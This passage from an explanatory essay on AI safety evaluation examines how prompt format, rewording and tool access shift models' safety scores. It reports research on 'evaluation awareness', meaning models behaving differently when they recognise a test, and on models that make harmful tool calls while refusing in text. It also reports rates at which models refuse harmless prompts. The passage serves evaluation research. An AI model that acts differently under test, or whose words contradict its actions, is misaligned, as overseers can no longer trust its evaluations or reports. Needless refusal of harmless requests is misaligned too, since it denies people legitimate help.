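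Part of the loss occurred because the software had usually dropped the answer options from the separate requests. Gringras put the options back, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 through the software, and it gave 186 with the options restored. For four of the five models, restoring the options recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss. It recovered none of the loss for Llama 4, so missing options can't be the whole cause.

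Unreadable answers can cause the same confusion, because many tests count them as unsafe. With the ReAct loop, Gemini 3 Pro's score on the multiple-choice tests fell by 1.6 points when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe and rose by 0.6 when he left them out. Reporting both figures, along with the share of unreadable answers, lets readers see the problem.

A model might also behave differently in a test because it has recognised the test, which would be much more serious than a format effect. Researchers look for this "evaluation awareness" partly by training probes on a model's internal vectors. But benchmark questions tend to share a layout that ordinary chats lack. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that such probes may respond to the layout rather than to being tested, though it used only simple linear probes on one 8-billion-parameter model. *Evaluation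 Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova in which training on pairs that separated layout from context did recover a genuine signal.

The same separation works for behaviour. A tester can write test-like and realistic situations and present each in both a benchmark layout and a chat layout. If the model's behaviour changes with the layout regardless of the situation, format is the better explanation. If it changes with the situation while the layout stays the same, it is more plausible that the model recognises the test, though other differences between the situations could still be responsible.

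If a model behaves badly across equivalent encodings after showing that it read the input correctly, that is better evidence of a bad disposition than one bad score. It doesn't prove intent, because poor reasoning or a misunderstood instruction could also persist across encodings. Gringras did not test scheming or dangerous capabilities, so it remains unknown how much format affects evaluations of them.

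### Problems that one format hides

Testing in a single format can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in a standard form and four others meant to preserve its meaning. They tested 250 harmless prompts the same way. The forms differ in wording rather than notation, but the same design would also work for notation.

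| Model | Unsafe in the standard form, % | Unsafe in the worst single form, % | Unsafe in at least one form, % | Harmless prompts newly refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 18.0 |

No single form was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 McNemar tests against the standard form, six remained significant after Holm's correction, and most of those showed fewer unsafe answers than the standard form. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no worse in any other form than in the standard one, but almost twice as many requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one form as in the standard form. The average scores did not show this because different requests failed in different forms.

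If a request counts as a failure when any of its five forms draws an unsafe answer, the model has five chances to fail, and random variation alone could raise the total. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran the standard form five times on two of the models. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording, but no request that first got a safe answer got an unsafe one when repeated. Human labels on 185 responses agreed closely with the judge's labels.

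The last column is evidence that the result is not due to a weakness of safety training alone. Changing the form also made the models refuse harmless prompts they had answered before, at similar rates. The harmful and harmless prompts covered different topics, so the rates are only roughly comparable. According to the judge, some rewrites also softened the request, but leaving those out hardly changed the totals. The models are now old, and current ones may be more consistent.

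On average, testing one form found 53 percent of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, and testing three found 85 percent. These shares apply only to the five forms tested, and a sixth might have revealed more failures.

A test that checks only a model's text can miss a failure in its actions. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6 percent of open-weight models' harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. A text-only test would have scored those turns as safe. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which uses 2,304 matched prompts, also found that refusal in text does not reliably carry over to tool calls. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused less often when tools were available, and even less often when they were meant to act through those tools.

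Giving a model a tool changes both what it can do and how it answers, so these results don't measure the effect of format alone. They still show that a safety test for an agent has to score the text and the tool call separately.

### One shared format or each model's best

Anyone comparing models must choose between giving them all the same format and finding the format that works best for each. These comparisons measure different things. The dispute over ARC Prize's neutral harness was about this choice.

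Testing all the models in one format, fixed in advance, shows how they compare under the same conditions. The comparison is most informative when the format matches the one used by the software in which the models will run. A shared format can still favour a model that was trained on similar text, though the effect is often small. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) measured how many instructions five models followed in Markdown and in plain text, and four of them did not do consistently better in either format. The fifth, Qwen 35B, did better with plain text in most cases, by 4.8 points when the prompt held 160 instructions.

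A model's score in its best format shows what it can do when set up well. This is the right measure for a developer who can choose the format, and for a test of dangerous capabilities, where an awkward encoding could make a capable model look harmless. But choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. In the 200-question example, the top score among ten equally good formats would exceed the true level by nearly 3 points on average. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed between evaluation conditions, especially when few runs were available. The tester should choose the format on one set of questions, measure the score on another, and try the same number of formats for every model.

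Neither choice suits a test of refusals, because a user or an attacker may write in a format the tester did not pick. The useful figures there are the failure rate in the product's usual format, the share of requests that fail in at least one of a stated set of formats, and the rate of new refusals on harmless requests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting when a ranking reverses under reasonable changes of this sort, instead of forcing the models into one order.
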